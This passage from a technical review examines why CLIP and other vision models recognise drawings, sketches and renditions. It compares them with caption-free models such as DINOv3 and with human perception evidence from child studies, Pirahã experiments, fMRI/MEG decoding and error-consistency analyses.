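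This degree of robustness evidently doesn't require full captions, but the experiment still used some language. A drawing and a photograph both titled "lion" would have received the same label, so the word could still connect them. The average also includes results on new photographs, so it doesn't show whether the models were equally good on renditions.

Fang and colleagues argue that the training distribution is the cause, partly by ruling out others. Taori's group had already shown that training on a random part of a collection changes accuracy but not effective robustness, which is evidence against dataset size as the cause. Rewording class names in over a hundred ways, sometimes by adding random words, gave no real gain in robustness. Models trained on ImageNet with SimCLR and similar contrastive methods had little or no effective robustness. But changing the training pictures from ImageNet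 to YFCC-15M raised effective robustness, with or without full captions. Fang and colleagues conclude that language helps indirectly, because it lets engineers use a wide range of web pictures without labelling them by hand. Consistent with this, CLIP's accuracy dropped sharply when Mayilvahanan's team removed renditions from LAION.

### CLIP and classifiers on equal mixtures of styles

The mixtures of photographs and renditions in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* allow a better test of the shared word's effect. Kempf's team also trained ordinary classifiers on these mixtures and reports that CLIP had consistently higher effective robustness, but its advantage is less clear in the raw accuracies. The table gives these accuracies, in per cent, on the 15 held-out objects for models trained on photographs and every other style.

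| Test style | CLIP, style left out | Classifier, style left out | CLIP, 330 other classes in the style | Classifier, 330 other classes in the style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch | 30.1 | 27.4 | 28.1 | 22.2 |
| Clip art | 27.4 | 30.8 | 27.6 | 25.0 |
| Painting | 33.8 | 35.7 | 34.6 | 28.6 |
| Quickdraw | 4.8 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

When training left out the test style, the classifier was more accurate than CLIP in every style except sketches, including infographics (14.5% against 13.6%). CLIP's advantage was clearest when training included the test style for other objects, where it led by about six points on both sketches and paintings. The shortcut that sketches always show one of the 330 classes seems to mislead classifiers more than it misleads CLIP.

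Kempf and colleagues suggest that CLIP benefits from richer captions. Only the ImageNet photographs had rich captions, while the template captions for DomainNet's renditions named only the class and sometimes the style. Any benefit from detailed text would therefore have to carry over from photographs to drawings.

Another possible explanation is the number of classes compared at each training step. A classifier compares every training picture with all its classes, so each sketch of a teapot lowers the score for "lion" on sketches, and the training set has no sketched lions to raise it again. CLIP compares a picture only with the texts in the current batch, which often don't mention a lion.

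*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that this difference matters for rare classes. Robustness here means that a model's accuracy on a class depends little on how many training pictures the class has, which is separate from robustness to renditions. CLIP was more robust in this sense than classifiers. More descriptive captions helped, but CLIP kept much of its advantage even when its texts contained only class names. A sample of 1,024 pictures from ImageNet-Captions covers only about 600 classes. Classifiers trained to choose among a random subset of classes at each step became about as robust as CLIP trained on class names.

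In an extreme version, Wen and colleagues removed all training pictures of some classes. Giving the classifier fixed class weights from CLIP's text encoder barely helped on its own. When they also used random subsets of classes during training, the classifier recognised the missing classes about as well as a CLIP model with the same text encoder.

When sketches of an object are held out of training, the model has no examples of that object in that style, much as it has no examples of a missing class. Kempf's classifiers could therefore be retrained with random subsets of classes. If this closed the gap to CLIP on sketches, the way CLIP compares texts would explain its advantage better than the content of the captions.

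### When detailed captions should help

In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) dispute Fang's conclusion and offer a theory of how captions make a model robust. Suppose nearly all training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. Grass varies little while cows differ in shape and colour, so the ground is an easier cue for a classifier to learn than the animal. Contrastive training also has to match each photograph of a cow with its own caption instead of another cow's. If captions describe individual cows, the encoders must represent how cows differ, which gives the animal more weight in the score.

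The theory assumes linear encoders and a simplified loss that adds up differences between similarities:

loss = (1/(2*n*(*n* − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ [(*s*ᵢⱼ − *s*ᵢᵢ) + (*s*ⱼᵢ − *s*ᵢᵢ)] + *R*

where *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of picture *i* to text *j*, and *R* keeps the weights small. Let the animal feature *x*ₐ average +1 for cows and −1 for camels, with variance σ², and let the ground feature *x*g be close to +1 for grass and −1 for sand. If a fraction *p* of the training pictures show an animal on its usual ground, then after training

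score(cow) ≈ (1 + σ²) *x*ₐ + (2*p* − 1) *x*g

With σ² = 1 and *p* close to 1, a typical cow on sand scores about 2 − 1 = 1, and the model correctly chooses "cow". If the captions name only the animal, the σ² term disappears and the score is about 1 − 1 = 0, which favours neither answer. Under these assumptions, accuracy for animals on unusual ground is 69% with detailed captions, 50% with captions that name only the animal, and at most a third for a classifier trained on labels.

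Captions can also help by mentioning things other than the main object. If the caption of a wolf photograph mentions bare trees in the background, the model can learn that trees need not be green. A classifier would learn little about trees from the label "wolf" alone.

How much captions help with drawings depends on which details they describe. Mentioning a dog's pose or long ears helps more than mentioning its golden coat, because a pencil drawing shows the pose and ears but not the colour.

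Xue and colleagues also tested the theory on two captioned image datasets, MSCOCO and Conceptual Captions. Replacing the captions with labels reduced robustness on six shifted versions of ImageNet. However, they trained only small networks on top of frozen, pretrained encoders, so most of what these models could recognise came from earlier training. In a separate experiment that trained encoders from scratch, robustness fell when the loss no longer contrasted images with texts from the same class.

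This conflicts with the findings of Fang's team, who saw no gain in robustness from captions over labels. The quality of the captions may explain part of the disagreement. Flickr titles and tags often give little information about what a picture shows, while people wrote MSCOCO's captions to describe the pictures. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) found that, when trained on MSCOCO, CLIP's embeddings were about 2% better on average than SimCLR's for other classification tasks, but that a fair comparison required the same image alterations for both methods.

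The other findings are compatible with Fang's conclusion that the training pictures account for most of CLIP's robustness, because they mostly concern different questions. Wen's team studied rare classes, and Kempf's clearest result is about new pairings of objects and styles.

### Models trained without captions

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and DINO from scratch on the same 10 million web images, with the same transformer and number of passes through the data. DINO, like SimCLR, learns from altered views of pictures and uses no text. With a linear classifier fitted to each encoder, CLIP scored 65.8% on ImageNet and DINO 66.4%. On the new photographs of ImageNetV2, CLIP scored 53.0% and DINO 53.5%. Captions mainly helped with fine distinctions, raising accuracy on car models from 54.1% with DINO to 74.7% with CLIP, and on bird species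 from 43.0% to 52.3%.

The embeddings differed more than these averages suggest. The team looked for pairs of pictures with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in one model and below 0.5 in the other. Pairs that only CLIP placed close together tended to show the same kind of object or the same written words, even in different styles, while those that only DINO placed close together tended to share colours and style. One would expect this if a shared word connects different forms of an object. But the pairs are extreme cases, and the team did not test either model on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch.

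Larger models trained without captions do recognise many renditions. *DINOv2* (2023) and *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) give these accuracies, in per cent, for models with a linear classifier fitted to ImageNet's labels.

| Model | Training images | Captions | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | ImageNet | no | 37.0 | 25.5 |
| DINOv2, small | LVD-142M | no | 53.4 | 40.2 |
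| DINOv2, base | LVD-142M | no | 63.9 | 50.5 |
| DINOv2, large | LVD-142M | no | 74.6 | 59.4 |
| Proteus, large | ImageNet | no | 73.9 | 59.8 |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-G | LAION-2B | yes | 87.8 | 66.4 |

DINO, trained only on ImageNet, scored about the same on renditions as the ResNet-101 in OpenAI's comparison. DINOv2's large model scored twice as high after training on more pictures with a newer method, also without captions. It beat DINOv2's small model by 5 points on ImageNet but by 21 on ImageNet-R, so when models differ in size, it is easy to mistake the effect of size for that of captions.

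Proteus trained only on ImageNet's pictures, nearly all of them photographs. It learned to reproduce the outputs of a larger DINOv2 model, and it matched DINOv2's large model on renditions. A network trained on photographs can therefore learn to recognise drawings if its training targets come from a model that already recognises them. That model presumably got the ability from its own training pictures. Fang's use of OpenAI's text encoder had no such effect, perhaps because a caption's embedding carries much less information about a picture than another vision model's output does.

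In 2023, the best caption-trained models were still well ahead of caption-free ones on renditions. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a caption-free model that performs comparably to SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, two strong caption-trained models, on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The model scored ten points higher on ImageNet-R and six points higher on ImageNet-Sketch than the best DINOv2 model. High accuracy on renditions therefore does not require captions, though they may still make it easier to achieve with a smaller model or fewer pictures.

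The comparison also depends on how the models choose an answer. DINOv3 has no text encoder for class names, so its developers fitted a linear classifier to ImageNet's labels. Caption-trained models can classify without this step, and fitting such a classifier to photographs lowered the ImageNet-R score of OpenAI's CLIP by 4.7 points. Linear-classifier scores may therefore understate how well SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder can do with class names alone. Liu's two models avoid most of these problems because they were trained on the same pictures and have the same size and type of readout. Testing them on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch would show much more directly what captions contribute.

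## How people and other animals recognise pictures

CLIP models are much worse at recognising drawings if their training data contains no renditions, and the same could be true of people. Most children see drawn dogs and cats in picture books while a parent names them, which is similar to training on captioned pictures. Before comparing human vision with networks, we need to know how much people learn from pictures.

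### A child raised with almost no pictures

Hochberg and Brooks (1962), in *Pictorial Recognition as an Unlearned Ability*, describe a boy whose parents taught him words using only toys and other solid objects. They never named a picture in his hearing and kept most pictures away from him. He still saw a Japanese print in a room he often passed through and billboards along the roads, and six times in all he came across a picture book or glimpsed the label on a jar of baby food.

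At 19 months the boy began to look for pictures himself. He saw a horse on a television in the next room and cried "dog", and he pointed to a decal of babies on his high chair and said "baby". His parents could not have ignored such remarks for much longer, so the test began. It used 21 line drawings and photographs of things he knew, such as a car, a shoe, a doll and some keys. With one exception, he saw the drawings of an object before any photograph of it, so he could not recognise the photograph first and then apply the name to the drawing.

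Two judges who had not attended the test listened to tape recordings of his answers. They first heard him name the real objects, to get used to his pronunciation, and then chose which of eight words he was using for each picture. Their choices matched the line drawings far more often than expected by chance (the probability of matching this well by guessing was well under 1%). The method was crude, and Hochberg and Brooks suspect that one apparent "shoe" was really the boy's "thank you" for being handed a picture.

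The study involved only one child, and he had seen pictures before. Hochberg and Brooks concede that a child who had never seen any might have failed, though they think this unlikely. Their result still shows that a child can recognise drawings without being taught what pictures mean. In neural-network terms, he had seen some unlabelled pictures, and he applied names learned from solid objects to outlines on paper.

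### Infants and other cultures

Other evidence suggests that people need little training to recognise outline drawings. *The Spatiotemporal Neural Dynamics of Object Recognition* (Singer, Cichy and Hebart, 2023) cites a 1979 study in which infants recognised line drawings a few months after birth, and a 1975 study in which the Songe of Papua recognised outline drawings without previous experience of them.

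In *Pictorial Perception and Culture*, Deregowski (1972) concluded from experiments in Africa that perceiving pictures does require some form of learning. Part of this disagreement may arise because researchers tested different skills. Hochberg and Brooks point out that an earlier African study, by W. Hudson, examined how people judged depth in pictures. Someone could recognise a drawn antelope and still misjudge whether it is nearer than a drawn tree.

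The clearest cultural difference is in how people see two-tone images, which are blurred photographs with every point turned pure black or pure white. Shadows and objects merge into the same patches, so many viewers see only a jumble until they look at the original photograph. After that, adults in the United States usually see the object in the two-tone image at once.

In *Thinking for Seeing* (2011), Yoon, Witthoft and colleagues showed ten such images to nine Pirahã adults, hunter-gatherers with few visual symbols and little contact with modern media. The pictures showed familiar animals and members of the tribe, and the viewers had to point to an eye or a person. Eight adults at Stanford University took the same test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

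| | Pirahã adults | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Two-tone image at first sight | 22 | 73 |
| Original photograph | 87 | 100 |
| Two-tone image after the photograph, if missed at first | 30 | 100 |

The last row leaves out pictures whose photograph the Pirahã viewers had not recognised, so difficulty with photographs doesn't explain the gap. The team also tested ten Stanford students with the two pictures cropped differently, so that the eye or head was in a different place in each frame. The students still got 94% right, so the US adults weren't simply pointing to the same place on both cards.

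However, the researchers had adjusted each two-tone image by eye until it was hard to recognise at first and easy after seeing the photograph. If they tested the images on themselves, they selected ones that work for people with their experience. The groups were also small and differed in many ways besides their exposure to pictures. Yoon and colleagues themselves contrast two-tone images with line drawings, which are far less ambiguous.

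Young children in the United States have a similar difficulty. In one experiment, eleven preschool children had to mark matching parts, such as a nose, on a photograph and its two-tone version. The researchers used a modified printer to pretend that a machine had turned the photograph into the two-tone image. The children scored 0.66 out of 1, compared with 0.33 in an earlier experiment without the machine. Understanding how the pictures were related evidently helped them see the object.

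*Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* extends this work to children aged up to 12 and reports that the ability develops late. Practice and brain growth could each explain this, but the Pirahã results suggest that a mature brain is not enough. Yoon, Witthoft and colleagues (2014) conclude in *Cultural Differences in Perceptual Reorganization in US and Pirahã Adults* that this kind of recognition depends on experience and culture. People seem to need little or no training to recognise plain outlines, but a good deal to recognise some other transformations of a photograph.

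### How quickly people name drawings

In 1988, Irving Biederman and Ginny Ju showed people common objects for 50 to 100 milliseconds, either in colour photographs or in simplified line drawings of their main parts. People named the object or checked it against a name they had already heard. Average response times and error rates were almost the same for both kinds of picture, which suggests that recognising drawings takes little or no extra mental work. Colour gave no clear advantage even for objects with a characteristic colour, such as bananas. Biederman and Ju concluded that fast recognition depends mainly on edges, and less on surface colour and texture.

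*Effect of surface characteristics and style of production* reports, by contrast, that people named colour photographs fastest, followed by black-and-white photographs and then line drawings. Surface detail also sped up the naming of drawn objects, including some that seem recognisable from their parts alone. But when people only had to verify what a picture showed, photographs had no significant advantage. Surface detail may therefore help people choose the exact name, even if they could recognise the object without it.

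People can also make very rapid decisions about broad categories from drawings. In *What Kinds of Visual Information Are Used to Make Ultra-Rapid Category Decisions?*, Solberg (2004) followed the pictures with a mask, a second image that cuts short the processing of the first. People were about as accurate with line drawings as with photographs, and possibly more accurate. An artist chooses what to draw, and leaving out clutter may make the remaining object easier to find, so higher accuracy with drawings wouldn't show that lines carry more information than photographs.

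### Why lines work

The simplest theory is that the visual system responds to drawn lines as it does to the edges of objects. Cells in the early visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, respond strongly to abrupt changes in brightness. Such changes occur along the outline of a real object and along a pencil line, so both may excite the same cells.

But photographs contain many edges that artists usually leave out, such as the borders of shadows. A pencil line also has an edge on each side, while an object's outline against its background has only one. Hertzmann (2021), in *The Role of Edges in Line Drawing Perception*, argues that edges alone do not explain how people perceive line drawings. He accepts that edges are often the best predictor of where people draw lines, but explains this differently.

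His alternative is the realism hypothesis, which he introduced a year earlier in *Why Do Line Drawings Work?* (Hertzmann, 2020). The hypothesis is that human vision treats a line drawing as if it were an approximately realistic image. On this view, vision needs no special mechanism for drawings, because a drawing resembles a picture of a real object in unusual material and light.

A white ball lit from the viewer's own position shows how this could work. With θ for the angle between the line of sight and the direction in which the surface faces, a matt surface has brightness cos θ. For a ball of radius *R*, seen from far away, the brightness at distance *r* from the centre of the image is

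brightness = √(1 − (*r*/*R*)²)

A matte ball lit from the viewer's direction is brightest at its centre. Relative to the centre, its brightness is still 0.87 halfway to the rim, but only 0.14 at 99% of the radius. If an artist paints every part of the ball darker than 0.3 black and leaves the rest white, the only black is a ring at the rim, less than a twentieth of the radius wide. The result looks like an outline drawing of a ball, though the artist has only simplified its shading.

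An edge detector would also respond at the rim of this ball, so the two theories often predict lines in the same places. Their predictions differ more for shadows and painted stripes, which produce strong edges in photographs but are absent from a plain white object lit from the viewer's position. The realism hypothesis can therefore explain why an artist may omit them and still produce a convincing picture. It doesn't by itself explain why networks trained on photographs so often fail on drawings. If a drawing is nearly a realistic image, human vision must handle a wider range of materials and lighting than those networks can.

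Early in visual processing, people seem to extract more from a drawing than separate edges. In *Preattentive Recovery of Three-Dimensional Orientation From Line Drawings*, Enns and Rensink (1991) ran seven experiments in which people searched for one item among others. Participants quickly found junctions shaped like an arrow or a Y, such as three lines meeting at the corner of a drawn block. They took considerably longer to find T-junctions, which often appear where one surface passes behind another. A detector that responded to each line separately would miss these differences, which depend on how the lines meet.

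The third theory is that drawing is a convention, and that people learn what its marks stand for as they learn the words of a language. The boy in Hochberg and Brooks's study recognised drawings without being taught any such convention, which is strong evidence that this theory isn't a complete explanation. A weaker version remains plausible, because some marks in cartoons, such as the streaks behind a running figure, match nothing a viewer would see in the real scene.

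### Geometric figures and animal vision

Neither the edge theory nor the realism hypothesis easily explains how people recognise very simple drawings. People readily see a fish in an ellipse with a triangle attached, but a real fish has few edges where those lines are drawn, and no ordinary lighting would make it look like that. Mathias Sablé-Meyer and colleagues propose that people encode a shape as a kind of mental program that builds it from a few basic elements by fixed rules. This theory, discussed in *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues, 2026), may cover such cases. A drawn fish and a real one could match because both fit the description "oval body, triangular tail", even though their outlines differ.

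People in many cultures, including groups in Namibia and the Amazon with little formal schooling, perceive geometric regularities. Early members of our species made geometric marks at least 73,000 years ago. Pajot and colleagues mention engravings from 540,000 years ago that some researchers attribute to *Homo erectus*.

Monkeys, apes and birds can process some abstract visual information, but Pajot and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that, even after extensive training, they do not handle geometric shapes the way people do. Human children do so from an early age without instruction. A recent study suggested that crows can use some geometric features, but its critics replied that it included very few shapes, and that these differed so much that the birds could have told them apart without any sense of geometry.

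These experiments concern squares, parallelograms and similar figures. Recognising what a drawing depicts is a separate ability, so a monkey that ignores right angles might still recognise a drawn banana from its curve. The results suggest that people may have an advantage over other animals with stick figures and other geometric drawings, but they are weak evidence about how animals see detailed drawings.

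### Photographs and drawings in the brain

Brain recordings can show whether people process drawings and photographs in the same regions and at the same time. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, and locates brain activity to within a few millimetres but tracks it slowly. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. It tracks activity to within milliseconds but locates it less precisely than fMRI. With either method, researchers can train a classifier to tell from the recorded activity what a person was looking at, which is called decoding.

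In 2011, Dirk Walther and colleagues used fMRI to record people's brain activity as they viewed photographs and line drawings of beaches, city streets, forests, highways, mountains and offices. A classifier could identify the kind of scene from this activity about equally well for photographs and drawings, in regions from the early visual cortex to those specialised for scenes. In the later regions, the classifier also made similar errors for photographs and drawings in which kinds of scene it confused, which suggests that the brain uses similar information in both cases.

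Singer and colleagues combined the two kinds of recording for single objects. They showed people 48 objects, each as a photograph, a detailed drawing and a sketch, as in the earlier VGG-16 study. Usable fMRI data came from 23 people and MEG data from 22, most of them the same people. Each person saw each picture 8 times during fMRI and 24 times during MEG. For each of the 1,128 pairs of objects, a classifier predicted from the recordings which of the two the person was viewing, with chance accuracy at 50%.

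The MEG classifiers were most accurate 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, whether it was a photograph, drawing or sketch. An equivalence test supported the similarity of these peak times, which is stronger evidence than finding no significant difference. Accuracy was highest for photographs and lowest for sketches. Classifiers trained on one kind of picture and tested on another still did better than chance, and their accuracy also peaked at about 100 milliseconds.

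Singer and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to compare each brain region with each moment in the MEG recording. The match with the early visual cortex peaked after 90 to 100 milliseconds. The match with the lateral occipital complex, a region later in the visual pathway that responds more to objects than to scrambled pictures, peaked at 150 milliseconds. The order was the same for photographs, drawings and sketches, and they found no sign that drawings required an additional stage.

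Singer and colleagues describe this brain activity as tolerant of changes in form, not invariant to them. In both the early visual cortex and the lateral occipital complex, classifiers did better when trained and tested on responses to the same kind of picture than when trained on one kind and tested on another. The difference was smaller in the lateral occipital complex, as expected if tolerance increases along the visual pathway, but decoding was less accurate there overall, which could also explain the smaller difference.

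The early peak is also weaker evidence about recognition than it appears, because a classifier could have relied on the position of the outlines alone. As in the VGG-16 study, the drawings closely followed the contours of a single photograph per object. To check their pictures, the team compared them in an early layer of VGG-16. The distances between photographs correlated at 0.79 with those between drawings, but only at 0.41 with those between sketches. Shared layout could explain much of the early transfer to drawings, and somewhat less of the transfer to sketches.

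Singer and colleagues raise this possibility when they compare their results with studies of scenes. In those studies, which used several pictures per category, the similarity between photographs and drawings grew stronger in later brain regions or appeared only later in time. The participants in Singer and colleagues' experiment had also seen all the pictures beforehand and did not have to name the objects. The experiment is good evidence that familiar drawings and photographs pass through similar stages of processing, but weaker evidence about how people work out an unfamiliar drawing.

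### Concept cells and memory

OpenAI compared CLIP with brain cells that lie beyond these visual regions. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues described recordings from people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes deep in the brain to find the source of their seizures. The patients looked at pictures of famous people, landmarks and other things while the electrodes recorded cells in the medial temporal lobe. According to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, the best-known cell responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name, but not to other names. It also responded to photographs of her in costume.

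CLIP's artificial concept neurons resemble human concept cells. Quiroga's team had found a human cell that responds to Jennifer Aniston, and *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports a CLIP neuron for the television series *Friends* that also responds to Aniston, one of its stars. Human concept cells can also respond to a spoken name, whereas CLIP's image encoder does not process sound and can respond to a name only if it is written in the picture.

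The similarity matters for robustness only if the human cells help people to recognise pictures, and their timing makes this doubtful. Concept cells typically begin to respond about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, twice as late as the peak that Singer and colleagues found in the lateral occipital complex. Recognition does not necessarily happen at that peak, but the delay leaves time for the visual system to identify a face or object before the concept cell responds, in which case the cell's response would be a result of recognition.

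Brain damage provides a stronger test than timing. People who have lost much of the medial temporal lobe on both sides have great difficulty forming new memories, but they can usually still recognise and name everyday objects in pictures. This suggests that the concept cells there are not necessary for recognising renditions such as simple drawings.

Quiroga linked the cells to memory. OpenAI's researchers quote him as describing a transformation from visual shapes to "conceptual information", but his original words were "conceptual memory-related information", and he added that "you plug visual information into the rich tapestry of memory". The researchers disclose the omission in a note and explain that memory was less relevant to their subject. But memory is highly relevant to what makes recognition robust, because a cell that links a recognised face to memories of a person would naturally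 respond to a photograph, a sketch and a name, which all call up the same person.

CLIP's concept neurons, by contrast, come before the model's answer and can affect it directly, so evidence from the human cells can't show whether CLIP needs these neurons to recognise drawings. OpenAI's researchers worried that the name "concept neurons" might lead people to read too much into the artificial units. They preferred to think of the units as visual versions of the topic features in language models, each of which responds to a group of related words.

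A better human counterpart would be cells that respond to an object in many forms before the person recognises it, and whose loss makes drawings harder to recognise. The lateral occipital complex is a more promising place to look for them than the medial temporal lobe, because the lateral occipital complex responds earlier and carries information about objects that partly transfers between photographs and drawings.

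## People and networks tested on the same drawings

Brain recordings show where and when people process a drawing, but not whether a network would give the same answer. To find out, researchers give people and networks the same drawings and compare their answers. The errors can reveal differences that accuracy alone would miss. For example, a person might recognise a drawn horse by its overall outline and a network by a few strokes that resemble hooves. Both could still name 80% of a set of drawings correctly, but they would probably fail on different ones.

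### Comparing errors

Two good classifiers agree on most pictures simply because both are usually right. Error consistency, also known as Cohen's kappa, corrects for this. Suppose a person is right on a share *p* of the pictures and a network on a share *q*. If their errors are unrelated, they will be both right or both wrong on a share

*e* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

of the pictures. With *o* for the share on which this actually happens,

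error consistency = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

The result is 1 if both fail on exactly the same pictures and 0 if their errors overlap only as much as chance predicts.

For example, if a person and a network each name 80 of 100 drawings correctly, the agreement expected by chance is *e* = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If 12 of their 20 errors fall on the same drawings, exactly one of them is right on 16 drawings, so the observed agreement is *o* = 0.84 and error consistency is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. With the same 80% accuracy, error consistency would be 0 if four errors coincided and −0.25 if none did.

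The measure does not distinguish between different wrong answers. If a person labels a drawn wolf a dog and a network labels it a teapot, the two still count as agreeing.

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues used error consistency to compare 90 people with 52 networks on 17 sets of altered pictures. In the sketch test, seven people each classified 800 pictures from ImageNet-Sketch. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and the viewer chose one of 16 categories, such as chair or dog. For the networks, the team averaged the probabilities of the ImageNet classes within each category.

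People made errors on much the same sketches as other people, and most networks on much the same sketches as other networks, whatever their design or training objective. This division between people and networks was less clear for some networks with very large training sets, above all the two SWSL models, which are convolutional networks trained on 940 million images, and CLIP. Geirhos and colleagues report that some of these networks were the first whose errors were more like people's than like those of standard networks.

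The training pictures seem to affect these errors more than the architecture does. The table gives the error consistency between an ordinary ResNet-50 and four other networks.

| ResNet-50 compared with | Sketches | Outlines | Silhouettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, also trained on ImageNet | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| A small vision transformer, also trained on ImageNet | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50 trained on Stylized ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
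| BagNet limited to 9 × 9 pixels | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

On sketches, two networks with different designs but the same training photographs made more similar errors than two with the same design but different training pictures. The team suspects that networks trained on the same collection learn the same shortcuts. BagNet is an exception, but it fits this idea because it works from tiny squares of the image and so cannot use many of those shortcuts.

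On sketches and four other sets, including silhouettes and outlines, more accurate networks also made more human-like errors. Part of this relation may come from the formula for error consistency, which limits how high a network can score if it is much less accurate than the person. If a person is right on 90 of 100 drawings and a network on 50, error consistency can't exceed 0.2, even if the network fails on all ten drawings that the person misses. For a network that is right on 80, the limit is about 0.62.

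On the other 12 sets, networks were often more accurate than people, but more accurate networks did not make more human-like errors. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images, had the highest accuracy across all 17 sets (82.9%, against 70.8% for CLIP and 55.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50). But its average error consistency with people was 0.169, lower than ResNet-50's 0.208 and CLIP's 0.281. This is the study's clearest evidence that a network can be highly accurate without recognising things the way people do.

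CLIP ranked first on average error consistency, but *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) later found fairly wide confidence intervals around these averages. Each model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking, so small differences between models mean little.

Geirhos and colleagues also looked for the cause of CLIP's good results. They relabelled ImageNet with CLIP's answers and trained a ResNet-50 on those labels, but it was no more robust than an ordinary one. The ResNet-50 version of CLIP did poorly on most of the 17 sets, so the training objective alone was not enough either. All these models date from 2021 or earlier. People saw each picture for only a fifth of a second and might have done better with more time.

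### Sketches with controlled amounts of detail

ImageNet-Sketch mixes detailed drawings with sparse ones, so it can't show how recognition changes as a drawing loses detail. In *SEVA*, Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues (2023) collected sketches to study this. They chose 128 kinds of object, such as lions, banjos and cars, with 16 colour photographs of each. More than 5,500 people drew 16 objects apiece, each from a photograph shown with the object's name. The team randomly assigned each participant a time limit of 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds per drawing. They asked for a recognisable lion, say, rather than a copy of the particular lion in the photograph, and told participants not to add text or background. They collected 89,797 sketches, and those made under shorter limits had fewer strokes.

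In another experiment, 1,709 people, some of whom had also drawn sketches, labelled a sample of 8,192 sketches. They typed labels from a list of 1,854 object names and could give each sketch up to five. The team then pooled the labels for each set of 16 sketches that showed the same kind of object and were drawn under the same time limit, such as lions drawn in 4 seconds.

They calculated three numbers from each pool. Accuracy is the share of labels that name the right object. Entropy measures how widely the labels are spread. With *p*ᵢ for the share of label *i*,

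entropy = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

which is 0 if every label is the same and grows as the labels become more varied. Semantic neighbour preference measures whether the labels are close in meaning to the right one. It is near 1 if related labels dominate and about 0.5 if related and unrelated labels are equally common. The table gives the human averages.

| Time limit for drawing | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Semantic neighbour preference |
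|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 3.1 | 1.96 | 0.63 |
| 8 seconds | 8.2 | 1.81 | 0.70 |
| 16 seconds | 13.9 | 1.69 | 0.75 |
| 32 seconds | 19.9 | 1.56 | 0.79 |

Even with 32 seconds of drawing time, only a fifth of the labels were right. The scoring probably accounts for some of this, since a person who wrote "lion" and added "tiger" as a second guess contributed one right label and one wrong one. Most participants also drew with a mouse or trackpad. Still, people are far from perfect with quick sketches, so a network that named every 4-second drawing correctly would not be behaving like a person.

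Mukherjee and colleagues tested 17 networks, including VGG-19, ResNet-50, DINO, SWSL and CLIP. For each network, they trained a linear classifier on the last block's activations for some of the sketches and tested it on the rest. Like people, the networks did better with more detailed sketches, giving them labels that were less varied and closer in meaning to the right one.

The classifiers' absolute scores are not comparable with people's, because the classifiers were trained on sketches of the same 128 objects and could only choose among those objects. The team therefore compared patterns across kinds of sketch. A network counts as well aligned with people if it has trouble with the same objects at the same time limits and its labels vary most where people's do.

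The networks aligned with people to some degree on all three measures, and those that best matched people's accuracy also tended to match their uncertainty. CLIP was among the most accurate and best-aligned networks. But on every measure, one group of people predicted another far better than any network did. The networks did not differ significantly in how well they matched people's semantic neighbour preference.

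This gap may be somewhat overstated, because people could name objects outside the 128 that the networks had to choose from. Such answers always differ from the networks' but don't affect the comparison between people. Giving people the same 128 names to choose from would remove this problem.

### Figures made from simple shapes

The sketches in that collection vary in detail, but most are meant to show an object's real outline. People also recognise drawings built only from geometric shapes, such as the fish made from an ellipse and a triangle. Pajot and colleagues tested convolutional networks and vision transformers on such figures in 2026, after two easier experiments with shapes that don't depict anything.

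In the first of these, 330 people looked for the odd one out among nine quadrilaterals, eight of which were the same apart from size and rotation. Dividing the success rate by the response time gave a measure of how different two shapes look to people. For the best networks, distances between the shapes' embeddings had a correlation of close to 0.9 with this measure. A model that counts right angles, parallel sides and similar properties reached 0.68. The human data were consistent enough that a model could have reached 0.99.

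The second experiment used 68 more varied shapes. After seeing one of them and waiting two seconds, 125 people had to find it among six. The team predicted the difficulty of a choice from the embeddings as

distraction = Σᵢ 1 / distance(target, distractor *i*)

so that similar distractors count for much more than dissimilar ones. For a small DINOv3 model, this correlated at 0.54 with people's choice times, once the team had removed the effect of the picture's brightness. Adding the length of the shortest drawing program for each shape raised the correlation to 0.71. The networks evidently captured some of what makes a shape hard for people, but missed something that a description in terms of drawing steps contains.

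Only the third experiment concerns renditions. It used 24 items, including faces, animals, plants, objects and places, each shown as a colour photograph, a line drawing and a geometric figure. To make the line drawings, the team simplified the output of an edge-detection program by hand. The geometric figures contained at most ten lines, ellipses, triangles and rectangles.

For each photograph, the team ordered the 24 geometric figures by the distance between their embeddings and that of the photograph, and noted the rank of the right one. They did the same for the other two pairs of formats. A network that ordered the pictures at random would place the right one at an average rank of

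(1 + 2 + … + 24) / 24 = 12.5

The best network, DINOv3 base, which trains without captions, had an average rank of 2.2.

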